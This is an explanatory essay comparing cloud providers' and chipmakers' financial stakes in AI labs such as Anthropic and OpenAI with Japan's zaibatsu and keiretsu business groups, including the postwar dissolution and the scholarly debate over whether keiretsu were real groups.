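# Cloud providers' stakes in AI labs compared with Japan's keiretsu

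## The partnerships and the comparison with Japan

Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon and Google together owned 28% of the company that morning, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Both companies also rent Anthropic the chips it uses to train and run Claude, and they resell Claude to their business customers and keep a fee. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models compete with Claude.

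Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

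Similar ties are common across much of the AI industry, and commentators have compared them with the keiretsu, the groups of companies that shaped Japanese business for decades after the Second World War. Some commentators partly admire the arrangement. More mean the comparison as a warning, though they disagree about what the danger is.

### The companies and what they supply

In the AI industry, a "lab" is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The two labs at the centre of these partnerships are Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Labs mainly need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. Nvidia is the main seller of these chips. Cloud providers buy them in bulk (Amazon and Google also design their own), install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are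 called hyperscalers.

Of these four suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google has invested only in Anthropic. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI secured $122 billion, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, with Microsoft also contributing. A month later OpenAI and Microsoft ended their exclusive arrangement, which freed OpenAI to make large deals with other companies. In late 2025 Microsoft had committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia had committed $10 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

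Labs want this money because they have to pay for compute before they earn income from it. A lab spends months training a model before anyone can buy it, and then needs more chips to run the model for customers. Data centres take a long time to build, so a provider wants a customer to commit before construction starts, and the lab has to guess now how much capacity it will need in 2030.

According to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, a running map of the industry's deals, Anthropic's amended filing listed $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, against $17.0 billion of revenue in the latest quarter. About half of the $895 billion falls due before the end of 2030, or somewhat more than $100 billion a year. At the latest quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, which must also cover staff and all other expenses.

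This does not mean that Anthropic is running out of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, based on the original filing, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, then brought in about $93.5 billion before costs, from 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Even that would cover less than a year of compute at the pace just described. Anthropic has promised to buy capacity with revenue that it expects but does not yet have, and the money it has raised from investors helps make that promise believable.

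Five economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, offer one ordinary reason why a supplier, rather than another investor, would provide the money. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier can see how heavily its customer uses what it buys and how fast the customer's business grows, while outside lenders have a poorer view of both.

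### Shares, votes and notes

A share is a portion of a company's ownership that normally carries a claim on the company's profits and value, and a vote on matters such as who sits on the board of directors. A company can also issue classes of shares that separate the claim from the vote. All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. The two cloud providers therefore gain when Anthropic's value rises, but they cannot vote on its directors. They may still have influence because they supply computing power that Anthropic depends on, and much of the debate about these partnerships is about how strong that influence is.

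A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company's shares. Its size is a poor guide to how much influence it gives. An investor with a quarter of the votes may usually get their way if thousands of small investors own the rest, but a quarter of the shares may bring no say if a founder controls the votes.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares on terms agreed in advance. If an investor lends a lab $1 billion with the right to convert at $20 a share, it is a creditor and owns no shares until it converts. If the shares reach $83, it can exchange the loan for 50 million shares worth $4.15 billion. As the share price rises, the right to convert at $20 becomes more valuable, so the lab owes more and records a loss. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion to the company having to revalue its notes after it became more valuable.

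Notes also let an investor put a lot of money into a company without owning a matching share of it. Siegler (2026) writes in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back* that Anthropic's founders needed billions but wanted to limit how much of the lab any large technology company could own, and that the notes let them do both. Amazon would own nearly a quarter of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but its agreement with the lab does not allow this. Siegler suspects that competition regulators would dislike it too.

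### The Japanese groups

The zaibatsu were large groups of Japanese companies in many industries. Before 1945, wealthy families controlled them through holding companies (companies whose business is to own other companies). The most prominent were Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo. The American-led occupation broke them up after the war, and some of the pieces later regrouped as keiretsu. Lincoln and Shimotani (2009), in *Whither the Keiretsu, Japan's Business Networks?*, describe these as clusters of independently managed firms that owned parts of one another, exchanged staff and favoured one another in business. Horizontal keiretsu brought together firms from many industries around a large bank, while vertical keiretsu brought together suppliers and distributors around a manufacturer such as Toyota. By 2009 Lincoln and Shimotani considered the whole system "mostly a thing of the past". Calling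 the AI companies a keiretsu therefore compares them with a system that had largely disappeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Americans applied the word "keiretsu" to their own technology companies long before the AI boom. John Doerr, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, adopted it in the 1980s as a name for the start-ups his firm funded, according to a *Fortune* article by Warner (1998). He used it favorably, to mean a network of companies that share experience and information, with Kleiner's partners moving quickly from one to another (Corcoran 1996). In October 1997, *The New Yorker* published an article by Ken Auletta titled "American Keiretsu". *A Historical Perspective on the Japanese Keiretsu* (Klim 2021) cites that article when introducing the term.

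One of Warner's examples resembles a small AI deal. In 1998 the search company Excite wanted to pay the browser maker Netscape $70 million for the main search slot on Netscape's home page but had only $9 million in cash. The software company Intuit, which had already invested $40 million in Excite, lent it another $50 million, which Excite paid to Netscape. Kleiner Perkins had funded all three companies. Infoseek, a search company outside the Kleiner group, had a chance at the same slot until somebody inside the group encouraged Excite to offer more. Warner found no coercion and attributed the deal to personal relationships. A reader could just as well see friends helping one another, a group excluding an outsider, or $50 million passing through three related companies and being recorded as revenue by the last. Writers on AI have since focused on each of these interpretations.

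LOM Financial Group's *American Keiretsu* (2025) makes a favorable comparison. The investment firm described OpenAI's suppliers, investors and customers as partners who collaborate where economics textbooks expect tension. It likened OpenAI's long contracts for compute to the credit that Japanese banks gave to firms in their own groups. It also had worries, because Japanese group banks had quietly absorbed losses until the banking crisis of the 1990s exposed them. LOM thought the model works because OpenAI is a private company, free from quarterly reporting. Anthropic has now given up that freedom, so this part of LOM's argument no longer applies to it.

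The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote *The Nvidia-OpenAI Virtuous Circle Has an Ugly Side* (2025), also run by Advisor Perspectives (2025), in the week that Nvidia announced an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI. She argued that the overlapping deals were protecting a handful of giants with financing "that almost no one else can match". She also expected Nvidia to gain leverage over OpenAI and perhaps to push for a seat on its board. Nvidia actually put $30 billion into OpenAI's next funding round, for a stake that Siegler, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimates at roughly 3.5%. That stake gives Nvidia little basis for control, but the smaller sum does little to weaken Olson's argument about financing, since $30 billion is still far more than most investors could offer.

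The most common complaint is that the money circulates among the same companies. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan called the AI boom a "vendor-financing circle". The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s network of deals is propping up the AI boom* (2025) explained the phrase with an example in which OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia invests the proceeds in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys more chips. Axios' *OpenAI's massive AMD deal* made a similar point about "mega-blobs" of companies joined by investments and supply contracts, in which a setback for one company could become a calamity for all of them.

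Ron Insana, a financial commentator, tied this worry to Japan. Japanese banks owned shares in the other companies of their groups and counted those shares as part of their own capital, Insana wrote. When share prices rose in the 1980s, each company's gains lifted the others. When the market fell after 1989, the same links spread the losses and left the banks technically insolvent. Something like the 1980s rise has already happened in AI. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's stakes in private companies added $62.9 billion to its reported gains, most of it from Anthropic, as Lichtenberg notes. A fall in Anthropic's value would show up in Amazon's accounts in the same way. But Amazon is not a bank and can stay solvent without its Anthropic shares, so it would not simply suffer the same damage as the Japanese banks Insana describes.

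The loops are common among the biggest deals. Frost and colleagues studied investments by AI firms in other AI firms from 2021 to 2025. The investor and the target also traded with each other in 16.1% of the deals, which made up 46.4% of the money invested.

Nilesh Jasani, who runs the Singapore firm GenInnov, wrote in Asia Times that Nvidia's investments in its own suppliers have only "surface similarities" to Japan's keiretsu. He preferred to compare them with the 2012 deals in which Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought stakes in ASML, which makes chipmaking machines that all three needed. That comparison fits Nvidia's deals well, but it fits the cloud providers' stakes in AI labs less well because the cloud providers are investing in their customers. Siegler thinks these stakes are hedges, since a provider whose own models lose to Claude or ChatGPT would still own part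 of the winner.

### Four questions in one

People who argue over the word "keiretsu" are often arguing about different things. One is the descriptive question of whether the AI partnerships have the parts of a Japanese group, such as shareholdings that run in both directions and a bank or manufacturer in the middle. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own stakes in two rival labs, which already makes it hard to say where one group would end and another begin.

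The ties could harm competition even if "keiretsu" is the wrong label for them. Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue from customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider's marketplace in 2023, and roughly 44% in the first three quarters of 2026. Its prospectus says that these arrangements let the providers see its prices and terms, and that the providers may put the compute needs of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of its own. On the other hand, the providers' money helped pay for a lab that now competes with their own models.

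The partnerships could also affect safety. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $231 billion with Google and Amazon over the next seven to ten years, "regardless of actual usage". It would owe that money even if it judged a new model too dangerous to release and had to wait for the income. Shareholders without votes cannot order a release, but a fixed bill might still pressure a lab's managers to release a model. How strong that pressure is, and whether large shareholders who fear a disaster would push for a delay, depends on the contracts and the lab's cash reserves.

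If a few companies supply every leading lab, governments may gain leverage because they have only a few companies to regulate. But those companies may gain leverage too, because officials may hesitate to restrain a company whose troubles would spread to its suppliers, its investors and the wider economy. The US government also has its own money in the industry. Axios pointed out that the Trump administration decided to take 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, and that Nvidia, which supplies both labs, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel.

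## Zaibatsu and their dissolution after 1945

Ericson (2021) notes in *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families* that many historians consider the occupation's break-up of the zaibatsu only partly successful, because most of the groups' subsidiaries were never split up and tended to regroup after the occupation ended in 1952. The break-up is an obvious precedent for whether a government could undo the ties between cloud providers and AI labs, so it matters which of the zaibatsu's ties came back.

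### How a pyramid multiplied control

A zaibatsu family used layers of companies to control more capital than it owned. Suppose a family owns 51% of company A, and A owns 51% of company B. The family can elect A's board, which votes A's shares in B, so the family controls both companies. But if B pays out ¥100 of profit, A receives ¥51, and the family's share of that is ¥26 (0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26). Outsiders have provided almost three-quarters of B's capital but cannot outvote the family. A third layer reduces the family's economic interest to 13% without reducing its control.

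This gap between control and economic interest gives the family an incentive to shift profits from B to A. If the family makes B sell goods to A for ¥100 less than they are worth, it loses ¥26 through B and gains ¥51 through A. B's outside shareholders pay for most of the transfer. Economists call such transfers tunnelling.

*Been There, Done That* (Morck and Nakamura, 2003) gives an example of a bigger pyramid. A family with ¥1 billion sells just under half the shares of its company to the public, uses the proceeds to set up two more companies on the same terms, and repeats the process with each new company. After five layers, it controls 31 companies with ¥17 billion of assets, ¥16 billion of which came from outside investors. If the family had raised that ¥16 billion by selling shares in a single company, it would have kept less than 6% of the votes.

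In 1909 the council of the Mitsui family's eleven branches put a new holding company at the top of the group, with the Mitsui Bank, Mitsui Mining and the trading company Mitsui Bussan directly below. *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean* (Morck and Nakamura, 2005) gives the group's ownership stakes in 1945. The family owned 64% of the holding company. The family, the holding company and the group's other firms together owned 75% of the ten firms in the first tier and 53% of the thirteen in the second, where the family held almost nothing directly. Multiplied down the layers, these stakes gave the family a claim on roughly 44% of the first tier's profits and 30% of the second tier's.

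Mitsui tended to keep its profitable firms near the top and move weak ones down. When its clothing business became shaky around 1873, for example, the family moved it to a lower tier and left it to distant relatives. Morck and Nakamura suspect that the pattern reflects tunnelling, the transfer of wealth from lower firms to upper ones, which would make the upper firms look better. They infer this from the firms' positions and performance, but Mitsui may have moved some firms down simply because they were bad businesses.

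Zaibatsu families did not always need majority stakes to control their companies. Mitsubishi's holding company owned about 30% of its direct subsidiaries on average, and those subsidiaries owned about 18% of the firms below them, yet the founding Iwasaki family could still dominate shareholder meetings. Amazon and Google are in nearly the opposite position with Anthropic, because their stakes are large but carry no votes.

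Each big group also had a bank, but before the war the strongest groups limited how much their banks lent to their own firms. The Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo banks made only 10% to 20% of their loans within their groups. The Taiwan Bank, by contrast, had made 72% of its loans to Suzuki group companies, and both the bank and the group collapsed in 1927.

By 1945 the families had already lost much of their power to the military government. It put dividends under state control in 1938, announced in 1940 that firms would be "set free from the control of shareholders", and told companies what to produce and banks whom to lend to. Morck and Nakamura therefore think it is an overstatement to say that the Americans dismantled the zaibatsu. But the families still owned their shares and could have expected to vote them again once wartime planning ended.

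### What the occupation did

General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, gave market power as the main reason for breaking up the zaibatsu. In 1946 the US State and War Departments reported that zaibatsu control of the banks kept independent businesses from getting loans, and that zaibatsu distributors could cut them off from raw materials or customers. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure, and critics of the AI partnerships worry about something similar with compute and cloud marketplaces.

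The Japanese government set up the Holding Company Liquidation Commission to carry out MacArthur's orders. The commission designated ten groups and 83 holding companies for dissolution. The firms involved had about 42% of the paid-in capital of all Japanese companies. Ericson recounts that on 8 October 1946 commissioners arrived at the Mitsui and Mitsubishi head offices, loaded 46 sealed boxes of share and bond certificates onto two trucks and drove them to a bank under armed guard. In March 1947 the government also designated 56 members of the ten families, who had to hand over the securities they owned personally.

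The commission then had to find buyers while the stock exchanges were closed. It offered shares first to each firm's employees, then to people living near the firm's factories and branches, then to brokers, and auctioned the rest. No individual could buy more than 1% of a company (Franks, Mayer and Miyajima, 2014, *The Ownership of Japanese Corporations in the 20th Century*). By March 1950 employees had bought about 39% of the shares sold.

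Most accounts say the families received bonds that they could not sell for ten years and that inflation then made almost worthless, but Ericson disputes this. A former chairman of the commission wrote in his memoir that it persuaded the Americans to let it pay in cash. He had an interest in presenting the commission as fair, but a June 1947 amendment to its rules did permit cash payments. Even so, a separate tax on large fortunes took 85% of the assets the families had to declare, and by the end of 1950 the real value of their net assets had fallen by 97%.

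The sales also hurt shareholders outside the families, because many group firms owned shares in one another. *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean* illustrates this with two firms. Each has a business worth ¥100 million and owns a million of the other's shares, worth another ¥100 million. Each has issued two million shares, so a share is worth ¥100. The commission then takes the shares the firms hold in each other and sells them to the public, and neither firm receives the proceeds. Each firm still has two million shares outstanding but only its ¥100 million business, so the share price falls to ¥50. This effect, along with tight credit and a flood of new shares, helped cause the Tokyo share index to halve between September 1949 and July 1950.

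Removing the owners would have achieved little if their chosen managers had stayed. In January 1947 the occupation extended its purge of wartime leaders to business and barred 1,335 executives from top posts in private companies. But its list of firms was not drawn up specifically to target the zaibatsu, and it missed six of Mitsui's 22 main subsidiaries. The *Law for Termination of the Zaibatsu Family Control*, of January 1948, closed the gap. It gave family members thirty days to leave their posts in group companies and barred them from returning for ten years. It also removed 2,798 officers whom Ericson counts as appointees, including some already caught by the earlier purge. These numbers may understate the turnover, because a January 1948 memo in the U.S. State Department's records reports that about ten people resigned to escape the various purges for every one removed.

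In April 1947 Japan passed the Antimonopoly Act to stop the zaibatsu from returning. The act prohibited holding companies, which it defined as companies with a quarter or more of their assets in other firms' shares. It also barred manufacturers from owning shares in other firms and limited banks and other financial institutions to 5% of any one company's shares.

The last measure, the *Elimination of Excessive Concentration of Economic Power Law*, followed in December 1947. It let the commission reorganise individual companies that were too powerful, after considering factors such as family control and whether a break-up would raise costs or reduce output. This law came closest to attacking market power directly, but the authorities used it least. A 1949 report to the U.S. State Department forecast a total of 13 reorganisations under it.

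That figure does not cover every company broken up. *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan*, by a University of Tokyo economist, also counts firms that split under a separate business reconstruction law. MacArthur's headquarters treated the two big trading companies, Mitsui Bussan and its Mitsubishi counterpart, far more harshly than any manufacturer. It forbade any new company to employ more than 100 people who had worked for either one. Former Mitsui Bussan staff set up as many as 220 small firms to carry on its business, and former Mitsubishi staff set up about 140.

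### Why the programme stopped short

As the Cold War deepened, Washington came to want a strong Japanese economy that could help defend the region, and splitting up large manufacturers looked like an obstacle. The policy also faced opposition in the United States, where the *Chicago Daily Tribune* in October 1947 called the treatment of the zaibatsu families "the biggest burglary in history". In December 1948 the United States told the other Allied governments that it had suspended its own proposal for wider deconcentration. Its statement, in the U.S. State Department's records, still described breaking up the groups as a fundamental objective of the occupation.

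The programme met resistance in Japan too. Eleanor Hadley, an American economist who had helped draft the policy and then worked on it in Tokyo, wrote the standard account, *Antitrust in Japan* (1970). She describes a Japanese government that resisted the policy while appearing to comply. It could do so because the occupation governed through Japanese ministries and had removed few of their staff. The purge removed only nine officials from the Ministry of Finance, which then worked to alter or get around many of the occupation's orders.

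The big banks survived because MacArthur's headquarters judged whether to break up a business mainly by its market share, and no single bank clearly dominated banking. Market share was a better test for a steelmaker than for a bank, because a bank's power over a borrower depends on whether the borrower can get money elsewhere. Officials considered designating five banks, including Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo, under the deconcentration law, but never did. The banks had to sell shareholdings above the 5% limit but could carry on lending.

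Legislators then loosened the ownership rules. A 1949 amendment to the Antimonopoly Act let manufacturers own shares in other companies again, and a 1953 amendment raised the limit for banks to 10%. The limit returned to 5% in 1987. Morck and Nakamura doubt that it ever restrained banks much, since banks could vote more shares through insurance and trust companies they controlled. The ban on holding companies lasted until 1997, when Japan replaced it with narrower restrictions.

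### How the reformed companies performed

The forced sales spread ownership widely. Franks and colleagues followed 45 large companies through most of the century and found that the three biggest shareholders held an average of 32% of a company in 1937 and only 8% in 1950. Because outsiders imposed this sudden change, economists have used it to study how ownership affects profits. Normally, owners decide how many shares to keep partly based on how well they expect the company to do, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

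*Corporate ownership, profitability, and bank-firm ties* (Yafeh, 1995) used data from a report prepared for MacArthur and found that the reformed firms tended to do worse than others in their industries. Yafeh attributed this to scattered owners who did little to monitor managers, and suggested that banks later took over some of the monitoring. His explanation fits the economic historian Tetsuji Okazaki's argument that zaibatsu firms had done better before the war because their dominant owners were more willing to hire professional managers. But the zaibatsu firms had lost more of their managers to the purge than other companies. Morck and Nakamura point out that this alone might explain their poor results in 1953.

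Miwa and Ramseyer (2001), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, used data on 637 firms in 1953 and 710 in 1958 to study how long the effect lasted. They started from the theory that competition pushes each firm towards the ownership structure that suits it. If so, ownership and profits should be unrelated in normal times, since each firm already has about the owners it needs. A shock like the dissolution should create a relationship, which should fade as shares change hands. As the theory predicts, ownership still correlated with profitability in 1953, but by 1958 the former zaibatsu firms had gathered their shares into fewer hands and the correlation had disappeared.

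Both studies suggest that the reform harmed firms at first, but they differ on the recovery. Miwa and Ramseyer found no sign that former zaibatsu firms sought closer ties with banks between 1953 and 1958, which counts against Yafeh's suggestion that banks filled the gap left by the dissolution. Neither result shows whether the programme was a good idea, because the occupation was not trying to make Mitsui's companies more profitable, and a firm that loses market power may well earn less.

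### What came back and what did not

The best evidence that dissolution failed is how well the old groups' companies did afterwards. Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo firms accounted for 14 of Japan's 50 most profitable companies in 1943, 11 in 1955 and 14 again in 1973, according to *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean*. The presidents of the Mitsubishi companies also began regular Friday lunches in June 1946, immediately after the family council was abolished, and the Sumitomo and Mitsui presidents had similar clubs by about 1950.

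But the people at those lunches were salaried managers, and no family could overrule them. Ericson, who thinks historians have exaggerated the families' ruin, found only scattered exceptions. Ōkura Kishichirō, for instance, got back a hotel and golf resort because its employees sold him their shares. In the mid-1990s a great-grandson of Mitsubishi's founder ran the Mitsubishi Bank, but as an executive, and the family did not control the group. Holding companies became legal again in 1997, half a century after the families lost power.

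Corporate pyramids smaller than those of the great families survived. Because the Americans looked mainly at market share, many manufacturers, including Toshiba and Hitachi, kept their subsidiaries after the war. Some local family groups escaped notice altogether, including the one that owns the soy sauce maker Kikkoman.

Hadley described the policy's aim as opening modern industry to all Japanese businesspeople rather than a chosen few. By that standard, whether outsiders could compete with Mitsubishi matters more than the return of its name. Honda and Sony became major companies after the war without joining a group, but two successes do not show how many other newcomers the groups kept out. The number of independent companies among the 50 most profitable rose from 14 in 1943 to 25 in 1955, but it had been 29 in 1929, so some of the increase probably reflects the end of the war economy.

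After the forced sales, companies from the same former zaibatsu again traded with one another and borrowed from the same bank, and in time they bought small stakes in one another to keep out hostile buyers. The sales had not removed their reasons for trading or borrowing. Similarly, if a government made Amazon and Google sell their Anthropic shares, Anthropic's contracts for compute would stay in place unless the government dealt with those separately.

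The lending ties grew partly out of wartime planning and postwar financing conditions, not just a zaibatsu tradition that survived the occupation. The Mitsubishi Bank began lending heavily to other Mitsubishi companies only when wartime planners directed credit to them. After the war, the fall in share prices made selling new shares unattractive, and between 1950 and 1954 new shares provided less than 20% of industrial firms' outside funding. Most of the rest came from short-term bank loans, and the occupation had not broken up the big banks.

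## Keiretsu and the dispute over what they were

Most scholars regard the keiretsu that grew out of the old zaibatsu as a new kind of business group. Two critics argue that the keiretsu were never groups, only lists of companies that researchers took too seriously. Much of the disagreement is about which ties make separate companies a group and how strong those ties have to be.

### Horizontal and vertical groups

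The members of a horizontal keiretsu came from different industries and often tried to avoid overlap, although economists normally use "horizontal" for companies in the same industry. Lincoln and Shimotani describe a "one-set" principle, under which a group had one large company in each major industry. Mitsubishi and Sumitomo mostly followed it.

There were six large horizontal groups. Three of them, Mitsubishi, Mitsui and Sumitomo, reunited companies of the former zaibatsu in the 1950s. The other three, Fuyo, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo, formed around the Fuji, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo banks in the 1960s and early 1970s.

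In a vertical keiretsu, most of the shareholdings were the manufacturer's stakes in its long-term suppliers and distributors. According to Morck and Nakamura, Toyota owned 15% to 30% of each of its most important parts makers, and other companies in the Toyota group held enough to bring the group's combined stake above half. Members of a horizontal group were closer to equals, though the bank usually led.

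### What tied a horizontal group together

One member usually owned only a few percent of another, but Morck and Nakamura write that these small stakes added up to a majority in the groups' core companies. If 25 members each own 2% of a company, for example, they have half of its votes between them. The president of each company decided how to vote its shares in the others, so the presidents could protect one another's jobs, and outside shareholders could not remove any of them.

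The main bank's loans were formally short-term, but the bank renewed them indefinitely. If a client needed more than one bank could lend, its main bank brought in other lenders. Those lenders relied on the main bank to monitor the borrower and expected it to take more than its share of the loss in a default.

All six groups had a presidents' club like Mitsubishi's, which usually met every month. In the early 1990s the clubs ranged in size from 20 companies at Sumitomo to 46 at Dai-Ichi Kangyo. The membership lists were public but the discussions were secret. Participants described the clubs as social gatherings, and they had a reason to, since openly coordinating their companies' business could have broken antimonopoly law.

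Banks placed their executives on the boards of client companies, especially when profits fell. In vertical groups, manufacturers sent engineers to suppliers to help coordinate design and production. They also moved surplus staff to suppliers, which let them cut their workforce while claiming to offer permanent employment.

Keiretsu members traded with one another less than is popularly believed. Lincoln and Shimotani, citing a 1992 report by Japan's Fair Trade Commission, say that members of horizontal groups did relatively little business with one another. Some of the favouritism between members was symbolic, such as serving Kirin beer at Mitsubishi gatherings and Asahi at Sumitomo gatherings. Members depended on the group mainly for finance.

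Sumitomo Bank used several of these ties when it rescued the carmaker Mazda in the 1970s, although Mazda had no seat in Sumitomo's presidents' club. The bank made new loans, sent in managers, negotiated lower steel prices, warned other group companies not to sell their Mazda shares and encouraged Sumitomo executives to buy Mazda cars.

### A defence against takeovers

The occupation's share sales had left individuals holding about 70% of the shares of a typical large company, so a buyer could build a big stake on the open market. In 1952 Kyujiro Fujinami, a former security guard at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, bought 250,000 of Yowa Real Estate's 720,000 shares this way and demanded seats on its board. Yowa owned former Mitsubishi property in Tokyo's Marunouchi business district.

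Yowa could not buy out Fujinami because Japanese law prohibited companies from buying their own shares. The Mitsubishi Bank and other Mitsubishi companies bought his shares, each taking a small block to stay within the limits of the Antimonopoly Act. Morck and Nakamura say they paid ¥1,600 a share, compared with an earlier market price of ¥240. The Shashi's *Split into three by the dissolution of the zaibatsu*, a company history, says eight companies paid more than ¥800 a share. Even at ¥800, Fujinami's whole stake would have cost ¥200 million, more than three times its earlier market value.

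Morck and Nakamura think the raid taught executives that it would have been much cheaper to own the shares before the raider arrived. Companies from the former zaibatsu began buying stakes in one another as a precaution. A member could still sell to a raider who offered enough. To discourage this, a securities firm usually kept the share certificates in its vault. A member that wanted to sell had to notify the firm, which then told the company whose shares were for sale.

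A second round of buying followed in the 1960s, when Japan opened up to foreign capital and managers feared takeovers by foreign competitors. The government helped by letting companies issue new shares to friendly buyers without a shareholder vote. Miyajima and Kuroki (2006), in *The Unwinding of Cross-shareholding in Japan*, measured how much of Japan's listed companies belonged to "stable shareholders", meaning banks, insurers and other companies that held shares for the long term. The figure rose from 23.6% in 1950 to 36.8% in 1955, and from 47.4% in 1965 to 62.2% in 1974.

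These percentages include friendly shareholders from outside a company's own group. They show that managers across Japan secured loyal shareholders, which they could have done even if the six groups had never existed.

### The case that the groups never existed

Yoshiro Miwa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, and Mark Ramseyer, a professor at Harvard Law School, called the keiretsu "a figment of the academic imagination" in *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2002). They developed the argument over several papers and a book.

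Miwa and Ramseyer begin with the membership lists that most studies used. In a 2004 manuscript for their book, they trace the lists to a commercial research institute that sold them in the 1950s to Marxist economists, who expected "monopoly capital" to dominate Japan. Western scholars then adopted the lists because they were looking for a distinctively Japanese way of organising business. This history is a reason to check the lists, but an institute with Marxist readers could still have identified real groups.

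Miwa and Ramseyer (2000) examined a standard directory of keiretsu, *Keiretsu no Kenkyu*, and found that it simply sorted companies by their largest lender. Compilers of other lists started with companies whose presidents met for lunch. Neither method shows that the companies in a group did anything else together.

The non-financial companies in a group held shares in few of the other members, though if the groups were real, members should at least have owned one another's shares. Banks and insurers bought shares in companies they lent to, but they seemed just as likely to do so when the borrower was outside their group. A group's lenders also did not usually favour the same borrowers.

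Economists usually tested for the effects of keiretsu membership with a variable set to one for members and zero for other companies. In a 2001 version of the paper, Miwa and Ramseyer argued that some of the published results came from badly specified equations or a few unusual companies, while others appeared with one list of members but not another. They said the only reliable results followed from how the lists' compilers had chosen members. For example, if a compiler assigns companies to groups by their largest lender, companies profitable enough not to borrow will tend to be left out, so members will look less profitable than outsiders even if membership has no effect.

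### How other scholars replied

Lincoln and Shimotani accept much of the criticism of the lists. Shareholding and borrowing are matters of degree, so a compiler who sorts companies into members and non-members must choose an arbitrary cut-off. But they argue that researchers can find the groups without the lists.

James Lincoln and Michael Gerlach, whose book *Japan's Network Economy* appeared in 2004, collected data on loans, shareholdings, trade and transfers of directors among 257 of Japan's largest companies. They then used an algorithm to cluster companies with similar patterns of ties. Two manufacturers that borrow from the same bank and sell through the same trading company could land in one cluster even if they never deal with each other.

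The clusters for 1978 matched the presidents' clubs fairly well. One contained eleven companies from the Mitsubishi club, one from another club, and twelve that belonged to no club, so the edge of the group was much less clear than its centre. The match weakened in later years, and by the late 1990s most of the groups had disappeared from the data. That decline is some evidence that the earlier pattern was real, since groups that a publisher had merely invented would not be expected to fade from the companies' loans and shareholdings. Miwa and Ramseyer could still answer that companies with the same bank will form a cluster whether or not they act together.

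The group a company was assigned to could depend on the method used to classify it, as these examples from Lincoln and Shimotani and from Morck and Nakamura show.

| Company | Presidents' club | Other ties | Cluster in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Mitsui, as an observer | Mitsui Bank, though Toyota had no bank debt | Three insurance companies |
| Daihatsu | Sanwa | Toyota, which rescued it in 1967 | Toyota affiliates |
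| Honda | None | Mitsubishi Bank | Mitsubishi companies |
| Sony | None | Mitsui Bank | Mitsui companies |
| Mazda | None | Sumitomo Bank | Sumitomo companies |

Toyota cannot be assigned to any keiretsu on the basis of its largest lender. Hitachi had seats in the presidents' clubs of Fuyo, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo, so classifying companies by club membership puts it in three groups. Morck and Nakamura suggest that Honda and Sony may have had no seats because Mitsubishi Motors and Toshiba already represented their industries.

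Estimates of the groups' size vary just as much. Lincoln and Shimotani, who distrust all such figures, cite one scholar who credited the six groups with 16% of total sales in Japan, and another who credited them with a quarter of postwar national output and 75% of the value of shares on the Tokyo exchange.

Like the critics, Morck and Nakamura distrust stories about harmonious cooperation, but they reject the critics' conclusion. They found that weak members of groups repeatedly got bailouts that similarly troubled independent companies did not. The Yowa purchase is also hard to explain if the Mitsubishi companies shared only a name and a lunch. Miwa and Ramseyer's critique therefore weakens studies that depend on the lists more than it weakens the claim that some of these companies acted together.

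### The unwinding since the 1990s

Bank shares had been a good investment while the cross-shareholdings were forming, but from 1995 they did worse than the rest of the market. Miyajima and Kuroki found that profitable companies with easy access to other funding tended to sell their bank shares, while weaker companies that had trouble raising money elsewhere tended to keep them.

Banks also had reasons to sell. A new accounting rule in 2001 made companies report shareholdings at market value, which showed that many banks had too little capital to support their lending. Some banks merged with banks from other groups. Sumitomo Bank joined with the successor of Mitsui Bank, and the Fuji and Dai-Ichi Kangyo banks became part of Mizuho. Miyajima and Kuroki found that the stake of stable shareholders, measured by market value, fell from 45% in the early 1990s to 27.1% in 2002. The figures for earlier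 decades use a different measure.

Vertical groups broke down in two ways. Nissan dismantled its supplier network under Carlos Ghosn, while Toyota took majority control of Daihatsu and the truck maker Hino. Lincoln and Shimotani also count Toyota's purchases as a move away from the keiretsu, because companies under central control are no longer a network of independent firms.

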